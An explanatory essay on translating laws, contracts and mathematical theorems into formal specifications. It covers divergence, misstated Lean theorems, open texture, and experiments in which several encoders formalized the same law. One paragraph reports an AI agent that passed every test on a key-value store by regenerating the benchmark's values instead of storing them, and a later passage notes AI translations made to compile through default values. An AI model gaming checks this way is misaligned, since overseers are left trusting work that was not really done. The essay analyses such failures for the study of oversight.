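# How faithfully written rules are translated into executable formal specifications

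## What it means to turn a written rule into a formal specification

A formal specification restates a rule, promise or claim in a language with exact rules of meaning. Laws, contracts, company policies and theorems start out in ordinary language and must be translated before a computer can apply or prove them. The translator, or encoder, may be a programmer at a benefits agency, a mathematician or a language model. The wording the encoder starts from is the source text. The glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) calls a language formal if it has both a formal syntax, which determines which sentences are well formed, and a formal semantics, which maps each of those sentences to a mathematical object. A specification is also executable if a computer can apply it to particular cases.

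An encoder can meet all of these conditions and still get the rule wrong. The translation then runs without an error message but gives answers that nobody intended.

People turn written rules into formal specifications in several fields. Governments program their tax and benefit rules into software, and some also publish or maintain legislation in a form that computers can execute, a practice called rules as code. On a blockchain, a ledger of which many computers keep matching copies, people store programs called smart contracts, which hold and transfer assets according to the rules in their code. Developers usually also describe in plain words what a smart contract will do with the money. People rely on that description when they pay in, but the program alone determines where the money goes. Mathematicians restate theorems in languages that let a computer check every step of a proof.

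### From intent to program

Getting from a legislature's intent to a payment into somebody's bank account takes several steps. The intent is what the people who wrote the source text, or those entitled to interpret it, meant it to require. Next come the source text itself, the formal specification, and finally the program that carries out the specification or, in mathematics, the proof that the stated claim holds. In a small system, the specification and the program may be the same file. A benefits calculator, for example, is often both the only exact version of the rule and the program that applies it.

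Meaning can be lost at any of these steps, including the first. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both readings fit the request, and a language model will pick one. Strictly speaking, neither is a mistranslation, because the request was already less precise than the intent behind it.

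Engineers divide the checking of this chain into verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program or proof satisfies its formal specification, and validation means checking that the specification matches what was intended. Verification therefore covers only the last link of the chain, and validation has to cover everything before it. NASA's engineers make the same distinction for finished products, where verification asks "Was the end product realized right?" and validation asks "Was the right end product realized?" Their validation tests a whole product in realistic use, whereas validating a translation means checking only the specification.

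Computers have become very good at verification, but they cannot take over validation in the same way, because one side of the comparison, the intent, is not written down. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines intent as having no authoritative recorded form, since any attempt to record it only produces more requirements. Lahiri likewise treats the user as the only oracle for a specification's correctness.

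Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's program raised throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test, but it did so by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on the fly instead of storing them. Nobody had written down the requirement that the program store the values clients supply. A machine-checked proof would not have helped, because it could have shown only that the program met the written requirements under the conditions they assumed.

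They call the distance between intent and recorded requirements the requirement gap, and hold that nobody can generally certify it closed. A proof closes only the gap between requirements and program. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which verification checks that the program fits the specification, while a human has to approve the specification's fit with intent. Both works add another kind of mismatch, between the conditions a specification assumes and the world in which the program runs. For example, a benefits program with a perfect specification still pays the wrong amount if its income data are out of date, but this is not a translation error.

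### Divergence, and when it is silent

Write X for the set of cases that a source text covers, I(x) for the intended answer in case x, and S(x) for the answer that the specification gives. The divergence is the set of cases in which the two answers differ:

D = { x ∈ X : S(x) ≠ I(x) }

A specification is faithful if D is empty, that is, if it gives the intended answer in every case the source text covers.

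Suppose a rule grants 100 euros to a household whose monthly income does not exceed 1,000 euros, and the encoder writes a test for income strictly below 1,000. The program correctly pays a household with an income of 999 euros and correctly pays nothing to one with 1,001. A household with exactly 1,000 should get 100 euros but gets nothing, so D contains a single case, x = 1,000. If whole-euro incomes from 1 to 2,000 are equally common, the program errs in one case in 2,000, or 0.05 percent.

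Whether a tester finds the error depends on how they test. A tester who draws 20 different incomes at random has a 1 percent chance of including the one that gives the wrong result. A tester who tries the threshold of 1,000 will find the error immediately, unless they have misread the rule in the same way as the encoder, in which case that test passes too. A silent divergence is a difference between the formal specification and the intent that causes no error message and passes the checks in use, so whether a given mistake is silent depends on the checks each office uses.

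The definition compares the specification with the intent rather than the wording. If the drafters of the household rule had meant "below 1,000" but written something else by mistake, the code would be faithful and the source text would need correcting. The definition also requires an intended answer for every x, but legal terms with open texture do not always have one, because nobody has settled how they apply to unforeseen cases.

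### A theorem that is not quite Fermat's

Mathematics seems like it should be the easiest material to translate, since its text is already precise. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its users build on Mathlib, a human-reviewed library that, by Hales's count, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. People used to translate proofs by hand, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary-language mathematics into a formal language, became practical in 2026. That September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem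 that its AI had generated in 11 days.

Lean keeps a formal statement, which is the claim, apart from its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive integers: if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, offers the following version on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n≥3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

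In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. It compiles, but for a statement this means only that Lean can parse it and that its parts have compatible types. The statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

No proof of a false statement will compile, so anyone who tries to prove it gets stuck and has a reason to recheck it. There is no such warning when a statement is true but weaker than intended. For example, restoring the condition that a, b and c are positive and adding that n must be divisible by 4 would make the statement true, but weaker than Fermat's Last Theorem. It would also be vastly easier to prove, because it follows from the case n = 4, which Fermat himself settled. Someone could still name it Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean would accept the proof.

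The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and offers Lean as an answer only to the first question. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can easily define a complicated-looking statement, call it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove something unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis.

When the source text contains an argument as well as a claim, the translation can also depart from the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that it did not correspond to the written proof. An encoder that aims only for a proof that compiles can use a different argument, which may establish the theorem but leave the written argument unchecked.

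### Ways of being wrong

A specification is too weak if it allows something that the intent rules out. Lahiri gives the example of a program that should list the elements two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, requiring that every element of the result appear in both arrays and that the result contain no duplicates. Both requirements are correct, but the specification doesn't require the result to contain *all* the shared elements, so a program that always returns an empty list passes. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". An automated check caught the omission, and changing an "if … then" to an "if and only if" fixed it. Across the whole evaluation, such checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labelling had missed.

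A specification is too strong if it rules out something the intent allows, as the household test does when it excludes a family with an income of exactly 1,000 euros. A specification can be too strong in some cases and too weak in others.

The weakest specification is one that everything satisfies. In mathematics, this usually comes from a hypothesis that nothing can meet, and *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* lists such vacuous statements among those that Lean will accept as proved. For example, suppose an encoder is formalizing the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and mistakenly adds the condition that the prime is also less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so it is easy to prove that all such primes are odd, and also that they are all even.

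The terms here can mislead because an extra condition has opposite effects depending on where it appears. It makes a test for who gets paid stricter, but it makes a theorem weaker when added to the hypotheses, because the theorem then covers fewer objects. The lecture's term for the second case is "over-constrained". Checking which answers come out wrong is safer than arguing over the label.

A formal specification can also be about something other than the written claim it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates in his Xena post that the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main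 results, so it would be unfair to call these mistranslations. The error arises when a reader assumes that a paper released with Lean code has had its main theorem proved in Lean.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Error figures in this field are hard to compare because people count different things. If ten agencies each encode the household rule and three of them write "below 1,000", the share of translations with any divergence, which may be called the translation rate, is 30 percent. The case rate, meaning the share of cases affected, is 0.05 percent at each of those three agencies and 0.015 percent across all ten. If the agencies then check their programs and only one of the three tests the threshold and repairs its code, the survival rate, meaning the share of divergences that get past checking, is two in three. The share of agencies that go live with a wrong program is the translation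 rate multiplied by the survival rate, or 20 percent.

So 30 percent and 0.05 percent can describe the same mistake. The case rate also depends heavily on which cases occur. If a state pension paid exactly 1,000 euros a month, and one household in twenty lived on that pension alone, the same missing equals sign would affect at least 5 percent of households. In mathematics the case rate is of little use. Buzzard's misstated theorem is false even though it fails only when a or b is zero.

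The survival rate is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on divergences that the checks missed, and finding those takes a better check. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which pairs real software issues with formal specifications, one auditor tried to write a wrong program that would still verify, and another looked for a scenario in which the specification and the issue disagreed. Whenever either succeeded while the set was being built, the specification went back for revision. The rate of findings in the released set is therefore close to zero by construction, as the project acknowledges. It doesn't measure how many first drafts were wrong or how many errors neither auditor could find.

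### The claim about oversight

AI systems now write more code and mathematics than people can read. Several researchers have proposed that a person overseeing this work could read only the formal statement and leave the rest to a proof checker, which would take far less effort than reviewing the work itself. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro described an early version in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where people need to understand only the specifications and the program that checks the proofs. Miranda (2026) writes in *Asking the Right Question* that "checking a translation is dramatically cheaper than checking a proof." The best case for the proposal so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. The proof runs to 17 million lines, but according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement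 it proves is exactly the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports working this way for five weeks, directing AI agents on everything from application code to a processor design without reviewing a single proof. Hickey also concedes that formal statements are hard to read, and so had the agents restate each specification in simpler vocabulary.

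## Theoretical limits on checking a translation

Anyone who reads a formal statement instead of its proof must still judge whether the statement means what was intended. No proof can establish this, because a proof relates formal objects to one another and an intention isn't a formal object.

Suppose an official at the agency with the household benefit writes the intent down as a second specification, and a computer proves that both specifications give the same answer for every income. If the official and the encoder misread the income limit in the same way, the proof still succeeds, but both specifications are wrong. The agency could check the second specification against a third, but at some point a person has to compare a specification with the intent directly. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) compares a formalized law to a set of axioms. Mathematicians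 can demand a rigorous derivation of theorems from axioms, but there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves."

This rules out proof, but people can still have good evidence. A single clearly wrong answer shows that a specification is unfaithful. With only 2,000 possible incomes, an official could check them all, provided the rule has an intended answer for each.

### Open texture

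Legal rules often have no such answer. In a 1958 article the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) Hart called this feature of rules open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet matters more than driving through the park, but not whether it matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car.

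In such a case the intended answer I(x) does not exist yet, so a specification can be neither right nor wrong about it. If the program must return "vehicle" or "not a vehicle", the encoder makes a decision that the lawmakers left to a court or a park keeper. The encoder can avoid this only by having the program pass the case to a person.

Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same year with the example of a working military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. If Fuller is right, even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose, so a list of vehicle types would not capture them.

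### How one clause forces several choices

Rules can be hard to encode for reasons other than open texture. Section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act 1981 covers newborn infants found abandoned in the United Kingdom after commencement, the date the Act came into force. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats such an infant as born there after commencement to a parent who was a British citizen or settled in the country, which makes the infant a citizen under section 1(1).

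"Newborn" is vague. A child one hour old is newborn and a child one year old is not, but no exact age separates the two. An encoder can set a cutoff at, say, 28 days, which makes the rule usable but decides cases that the word leaves open.

"Found abandoned in the United Kingdom" is syntactically ambiguous. If somebody leaves a baby on a ferry in Calais and a cleaner discovers it in Dover, the baby was found in the United Kingdom but not abandoned there. The encoder has to decide whether "in the United Kingdom" modifies "found" or "abandoned".

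The Act defines "after commencement" in a separate provision, which includes the day of commencement, 1 January 1983. An encoder who reads only the clause will probably test for a later date and wrongly exclude a baby found on that day.

The clause also has an unstated exception, or at least a gap. Sergot and colleagues concluded that if the parents turn up a year later and neither was a citizen or settled, the child's citizenship would have to be withdrawn. They found no provision for this and thought the drafters had not anticipated it.

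Open texture arises in cases that nobody had in mind in 1981. For example, if a surrogate mother leaves a baby at the hospital because the commissioning couple never arrive, it is unclear whether anyone has "found" the baby "abandoned". A sharper definition of "newborn" would remove most of that word's vagueness, but encoders cannot remove open texture this way because they would have to foresee every such case.

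### What the encoders of the Nationality Act learned

Sergot and colleagues wrote the Act in an extended form of the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules such as "A if B and C". Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983 without a lawyer's help. Vague terms caused little trouble because the team left them as open conditions. The program could then give a conditional answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The team also found less ambiguity and imprecision than expected, and could usually tell which reading the drafters intended.

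That last finding is encouraging but weak evidence of faithfulness. The team chose a fairly self-contained Act that had no case law yet, judged its own readings, and ran only a limited number of tests.

Negation caused more trouble. Prolog treats "not P" as true whenever it fails to establish P. This works well for exceptions, because the general rule then applies to anyone who cannot be shown to fall under one. (Catala, a newer programming language for legislation, has exceptions built in.) But the clause on abandoned infants contains a double negative: an infant qualifies unless somebody shows that neither parent did. If both negatives work in Prolog's way and the infant's parents are unknown, the program fails to establish that a parent qualified, concludes that neither did, and refuses citizenship to an infant the clause is meant to protect, without any error message. Ordinary logic is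 no better, because the two negatives cancel out and somebody would have to prove that a parent qualified.

The team counted the contrary as shown only if both parents were known and neither qualified. The user supplied the facts about the parents' citizenship and settlement. The team called this solution reasonable for most practical purposes but not entirely satisfactory.

Sergot and colleagues also had to keep revising rules they had already written. For example, under section 47 of the Act, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry later, which affects who counts as the father. They therefore had to change the condition "x is a parent of y" to "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule that used it. They saw no alternative to this trial and error for existing legislation. The Act also leaves open when an abandoned infant becomes a citizen. Its wording suggests the date of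 birth, but that date may be unknown, so they used the date of discovery and called the result an approximation.

### Programs need interpretation too

*The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (Grimmelmann, 2023) argues that programs need interpreting, just as legal texts do, and distinguishes three meanings that a program can have. Its naive functional meaning is whatever happens when a particular computer runs it. Its literal functional meaning is what would happen on a computer that works correctly. Its ordinary functional meaning is what reasonable programmers would expect it to do if it had no bugs. For example, if a program written to draw an octagon turns 135 degrees at each corner instead of 45, its literal meaning is an eight-pointed star, but its ordinary meaning is still an octagon.

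Verification works with a formal specification's literal meaning, which is exact. Whether the specification is faithful is closer to a question about ordinary meaning, and only someone who knows what the specification is for can answer it. Marieke Huisman, a computer scientist who replied to Grimmelmann's essay, proposes that programmers write the intended behavior down as a formal contract that users can rely on. Grimmelmann agrees that in many cases such a contract would be the best evidence of intent. It is still only evidence, because a programmer who wrongly believes that octagons need turns of 135 degrees will make the same mistake in the contract as in the program.

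Grimmelmann also points out that the meaning of formal code depends on agreement. In the programming language Python, 2 ** 3 equals 8 because its users agree on what Python is. Nobody seriously doubts the answer, though, so people can be practically certain about a meaning that depends on convention.

### A theorem about numbers that may not exist

Bastounis and colleagues argue for a stronger limit, namely that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation at all. Their example is a textbook with a computer-generated list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, each with integer coefficients and the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. The textbook's author picks a number e and makes this definition:

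nₑ = the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ

The author then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. This is school algebra, but rₑ is undefined if nₑ does not exist. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, for instance, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. Lean still accepts a translation, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. rₑ is then 1, and the theorem reduces to 4 = 4.

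Bastounis and colleagues call the question of whether nₑ exists an ambiguity, but unlike the ferry case, the definition does not have two readings. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) gives a more familiar example of mathematical ambiguity, the integral sign. Lean users have to choose among at least six formal readings of it. The theorem does not concern such choices.

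Its point of comparison is the halting problem, which is to decide for any program and input whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. A hypothetical device that could do so would also determine, for each n, whether the equation has a solution, because a search for one either stops or runs forever. Tests of n = 0, 1, 2 and so on with this device would eventually reach nₑ if it exists, but would otherwise never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even with such a device, no algorithm can decide for every e whether nₑ exists, which is what "harder than the halting problem" means here. Their proof uses a known result that an equation with nine unknowns can encode any halting question. Whether nₑ exists then becomes the question of whether a given program runs forever on at least one input.

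The Solvability Complexity Index (SCI) measures a problem's difficulty by the number of limits needed to solve it. The halting problem needs one limit. A procedure can run the program for s steps, then answer "yes" if it has stopped and "no" otherwise. As s grows, the answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but a person who still sees "no" cannot tell whether it will change. Deciding whether nₑ exists takes two limits, one inside the other. For the first m values of n, a procedure searches further and further for solutions until the answers settle, which is the inner limit, and the outer limit is taken as m grows.

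Adding more alternating layers of "there is" and "for all" to the definition gives, for every l from 2 upward, a problem that needs exactly l limits. No finite number of limits is enough for all of these problems together. The paper's informal summary is "harder than any computational problem", where "computational problem" means one with a finite SCI.

The result depends on several assumptions:

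- The list contains every polynomial with integer coefficients in k + 1 variables, where k is at least 9.
- The translator is an algorithm that always finishes, either with a faithful translation or with the verdict that there is none.
- It has to be right for every e and, for the strongest version, for every l.
- A text about a number that does not exist has no faithful translation.

### What the theorem implies for a single statement

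The theorem concerns an infinite family of texts, so it implies very little about one short statement that experts have studied. For any particular e, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, and a mathematician may be able to work out which. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, this took one line. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis does not raise this problem, because mathematicians have long known that the zeta function is well defined. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean code can show a theorem to be correct once somebody has translated its statement faithfully.

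This mistake also depends on requiring the translator to always reach a verdict. A translator that may answer "I don't know", and translates only after proving that nₑ exists, never makes it. The paper also acknowledges that a translator will have to answer "I don't know" in many cases.

I think the assumption about faithfulness is the most questionable. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that to say something about "the present King of France" is partly to assert that there is one. An encoder who reads the textbook this way can write "there is a smallest such n, and the equation holds for it" without knowing whether that is true. If nₑ does not exist, the formal statement is false, and nobody will be able to prove it in Lean. On this reading, proving the claim is hard, but translating it is not. Bastounis and colleagues can answer that they want a translation of the whole text, proofs included,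 in code that compiles, which requires proving that nₑ exists. This is a fair reply for someone translating a textbook, but it does not affect someone who only has to check a statement.

If a set of axioms proves only truths and a computer can list its proofs, those axioms must leave the question unsettled for some particular e. Otherwise a search through all proofs would decide every case. Experts would therefore get stuck on some individual texts, not just on infinite families of them, although nothing suggests that such texts are common in ordinary mathematics. The worst case also matters more to people who want to translate everything. Hales describes a project launched in September 2026 to put all known mathematics into formal code, and much of that material will get less attention than the Riemann hypothesis has had.

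The paper's 4 = 4 example shows a practical risk that doesn't depend on any deep theorem. An AI system that keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it can end up with a default value in place of a number that does not exist. A careful reader can catch this only if they know what the library function returns for an empty set.

The theorem matters even less for laws and contracts, because computation is rarely the obstacle. For example, being able to answer every mathematical question would not help a park keeper decide whether an electric scooter is a vehicle.

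## Experiments in which several people encode the same law

Programmers can encode even a speed limit in very different ways, although it seems to leave them much less to decide than a ban on vehicles in a park, since applying it only requires comparing two numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti had 52 programmers, each working alone, write code to find speeding violations in the record of one drive and issue mock tickets. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog.

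The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius on a trip of about an hour, and the researchers compiled the speed limits by hand. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They talked a third group through a detailed written specification they had prepared, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy.

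The programs differed because a speed limit does not define what counts as one offence. This rarely matters when a police officer stops a car, because the officer usually writes one ticket, but a sensor produces a continuous stream of readings. Suppose it records the speed once a second and the driver stays above the limit for three minutes. A program that treats every reading as an offence issues 180 tickets. A program that treats an unbroken run of readings as a single offence issues one, and a program that ignores small excesses may issue none. The programmers also had to decide whether speeding for longer is a more serious offence.

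Ars Technica notes that most police officers tolerate driving 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit, and some of the students found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes part of the spread to whether a programmer followed the letter of the law or its intent, which might allow for minor infractions. Some tolerance is arguably justified, because on hilly stretches the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

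Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could secretly exempt herself. The programmers may have doubted that their programs did what lawmakers wanted, or they may have disliked the idea of perfect enforcement, which few drivers would welcome.

The experiment shows how much encoders can differ even when a rule contains exact numbers. It can't show how many of the 52 programs were wrong, because no court had ruled on how many offences this drive contained.

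### Two weeks with the Copyright Act

The students at West Point had no legal training, which might explain some of the spread. For *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) recruited three encoders with legal training who had already worked together on a rules-as-code project. In the first week, each separately encoded the same four sections of Australia's Copyright Act 1968, which allow "fair dealing" with other people's work for purposes such as research or reporting the news. The second week began with a two-hour meeting where they agreed on key terms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

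They wrote in Turnip, a language of if–then rules in which one rule can override another and a marker can label a conclusion as, for example, an obligation or a permission. The basic statements in these rules, which are either true or false, are called atoms. To compare two encoders, Witt and colleagues divided the number of atoms they had in common by the average number that each had written:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / ((|A| + |B|) / 2)

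If one encoder wrote 60 atoms, another wrote 40, and 5 were the same, their similarity would be 5/50, or 10 percent. Witt and colleagues compared the rules in the same way. They then edited the files by hand to standardize capital letters and verb tenses, drop words such as "the" and repair rules that would not run, and measured again.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
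| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise from about 4 to 58 percent is less impressive than it looks, because much of it may only reflect the encoders' use of a shared file of atoms produced at the meeting. The two weeks also covered different provisions, and Witt and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. Cleaning alone raised the first week's figure to about 40 percent, so much of the original difference was in naming and format. The rules matter more, because they determine what follows from what. Even after the meeting and the cleaning, the encoders shared fewer than 40 percent of them.

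They may still have agreed about the law, because the measure compares text. An encoder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, with the same effect. Section 31(1)(c) is a harder case. It gives the copyright owner an exclusive right over the commercial rental of certain works in sound recordings, but not of computer programs. One participant wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. Another wrote a general rule and an exception that overrides it. Witt and colleagues accept both as technically sound. But by their account of the logic, a rule applies only once all its conditions are established. If nobody has said whether a work is a computer program, the single rule should therefore give no answer, while the general rule grants the right. The encoders of the British Nationality Act had similar trouble with negation.

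Other differences were about the law itself. Section 40(2) lists five matters "to which regard shall be had" in deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two participants encoded these as obligations, but the third encoded them as plain facts, which drops the obligation expressed by "shall". One participant used a single atom for "research or study" where another used eight. An Australian court considered research and study separately in a 1990 case, so Witt and colleagues think the eight-atom version is closer to the law.

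The percentages do not show that the encoding is correct, because under Australia's constitution only the courts can settle what a statute means. The courts also rule only when somebody's right, duty or liability is at stake, so an encoder cannot ask a judge in advance. The participants handled some of this uncertainty by putting an asterisk on vague phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work", that a person had to interpret. The percentages may not apply to other encoders, because there were only three participants, all from one project.

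### A law and the regulator's guide to it

Some encoders have to work from more than one source text. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (2024) describes a project, begun in 2021, in which Burdon, Huggins and colleagues encoded Australia's law on the design and distribution of financial products, together with the financial regulator's guide to it. The law requires companies to describe the consumers for whom they intend each product. The guide explains how the regulator interprets the law and what it expects companies to do.

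Three legally trained research assistants, who are also among the authors, wrote the code, so this is the encoders' account of their own work, not a controlled experiment. The law mixes precise rules with discretionary clauses and proved hard to encode, although the encoders had some reason to expect an easy text, since banks and insurers already automate much of their compliance.

Burdon and colleagues object to encoders who adopt the plain reading of a clause without considering others. They cite an analysis that found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision. To make the choice of reading explicit, they borrow three "mindsets" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. An encoder with a technocratic mindset looks for a technological way to achieve the rule's purpose. A coherentist wants the code to be consistent with the rest of the law, and a regulatory-instrumentalist asks whether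 the code will achieve the policy's aims.

An encoder working from both the law and the regulator's guide also has to decide whose intent to follow. A bank that wants to avoid trouble with the regulator might sensibly encode the guide. If a court later rejected the regulator's interpretation, the bank's code would still be faithful to the guide but not to the law.

### A bankruptcy rule with a known answer

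Bankruptcy in the United States cancels many kinds of debt, but section 523(a) of the Bankruptcy Code lists exceptions. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an excerpt of this section that covers debts from fraud, domestic support such as alimony or child support, and certain student debts. The student debts can still be cancelled if repaying them would cause the debtor "undue hardship". Each team built a small web tool that asks debtors about their situation and predicts how the section applies to them.

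The courts agree that the three exceptions have to be applied to each debt separately. Escher and colleagues therefore had correct answers for at least this part of the task, and could test every tool on invented debtors with different combinations of debts. Only 2 of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice. Some stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned that a student loan might be forgiven. Others treated a debt from fraud as forgivable if the fraudster enrolled in school. One pair of programmers remarked that this "doesn't seem right", but thought it was what the text said.

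On this part of the task, 13 of the 15 translations (87 percent) were faulty. The 95 percent confidence interval would be about 60 to 98 percent if the teams were a random sample, but they were not. Every team tested its tool, but the participants did not notice the errors.

Nine of the teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each group produced one correct tool, a success rate of 11 percent without a law student and 17 percent with one. Legal expertise made no clear difference, but with so few teams a substantial benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. If a law student raised a team's chance of success from one in nine to one in three, six teams would still produce no more than one correct tool about 35 percent of the time.

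The recordings of the teams at work are more informative than this comparison. The law students made no false statements when they discussed the law directly, but most of them passed their understanding on as a written outline or a flowchart, which added a step between intent and program. These outlines and flowcharts often left out what should happen after a particular answer, or ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. The programmers treated them as the specification, and some resisted corrections that the law students later made aloud. Nobody properly checked the outlines, and in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing the tool.

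In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student asked how the code worked, kept returning to the meaning of the law, and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code. In the successful team without a law student, the two members disagreed about the law and looked it up.

Legal training had a clearer effect on "undue hardship", which courts have to interpret. Most US courts use the Brunner test, under which debtors must prove that repayment would deny them a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits weigh all the circumstances and are more lenient. None of the teams without a law student used either approach. Six of them repeated the phrase and left the user to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one omitted the hardship exception.

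All six teams with a law student recognized the ambiguity. One referred users to a lawyer, but the other five wrote tests stricter than those the courts apply, because a sharp boundary is easier to program. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have forgiven the loans of people above it. The six tools that repeated the statute were arguably more faithful, since they left the question open, but they would not be much help to a debtor who doesn't know what the courts mean by the phrase.

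Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide cases. None of the six law students were, although four would have put their tool on a legal advice website. Escher and colleagues say the experiment's conditions resemble those at nonprofits and hackathons, where small teams with little experience of legal software work quickly. They warn against applying the results to companies that have spent decades refining products such as tax software.

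### Why agreement is not faithfulness

Two specifications can agree and both be wrong, like those of the official and the encoder who misread the household benefit's income limit in the same way. When a rule has a yes-or-no answer, two specifications disagree only in cases where exactly one of them is wrong, so comparing them cannot reveal the errors they share.

If two encoders each err in 10 percent of cases and their errors are independent, they disagree in 18 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer in 1 percent. If their errors all come from misreading the same clause in the same way, they never disagree but are both wrong in 10 percent of cases.

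The bankruptcy study suggests that people who encode a rule separately can make the same errors. If two of the 15 tools were picked at random, both would be faulty 74 percent of the time. Their faults would not always match, but several teams made the same mistake about fraud, and five of the six teams with a law student were too strict about hardship. A majority vote among those six would have favored a harsher rule than the courts apply. Having two people encode a rule separately is still a useful check, because it catches errors that only one of them makes. Agreeing on terms beforehand may weaken that check. If the three encoders of the Copyright Act had agreed on a misleading term at their meeting, their similarity score would still have risen.

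Two encodings with a high similarity score can still produce different decisions. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalize ten provisions of EU law. A language model matched the concepts across versions, and a solver searched for every combination of facts on which two versions produced different decisions. Even versions that shared most of their structure gave different decisions in many cases.

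### When both encoders may be right

Some disagreement between encodings comes from differences in the law between jurisdictions. A hardship tool for Boston, which is in the First Circuit, should sometimes give a different answer from one for New York, where courts use the Brunner test. Someone who compared the two without knowing this might conclude that one encoder had made a mistake.

In other cases nobody has settled the answer yet. Vernie and Grabmair found that the models split evenly over whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use biometric data to categorize people by race for law enforcement, and legal commentators disagree too. If a team of encoders voted on it, the code would hide an open legal question from its users.

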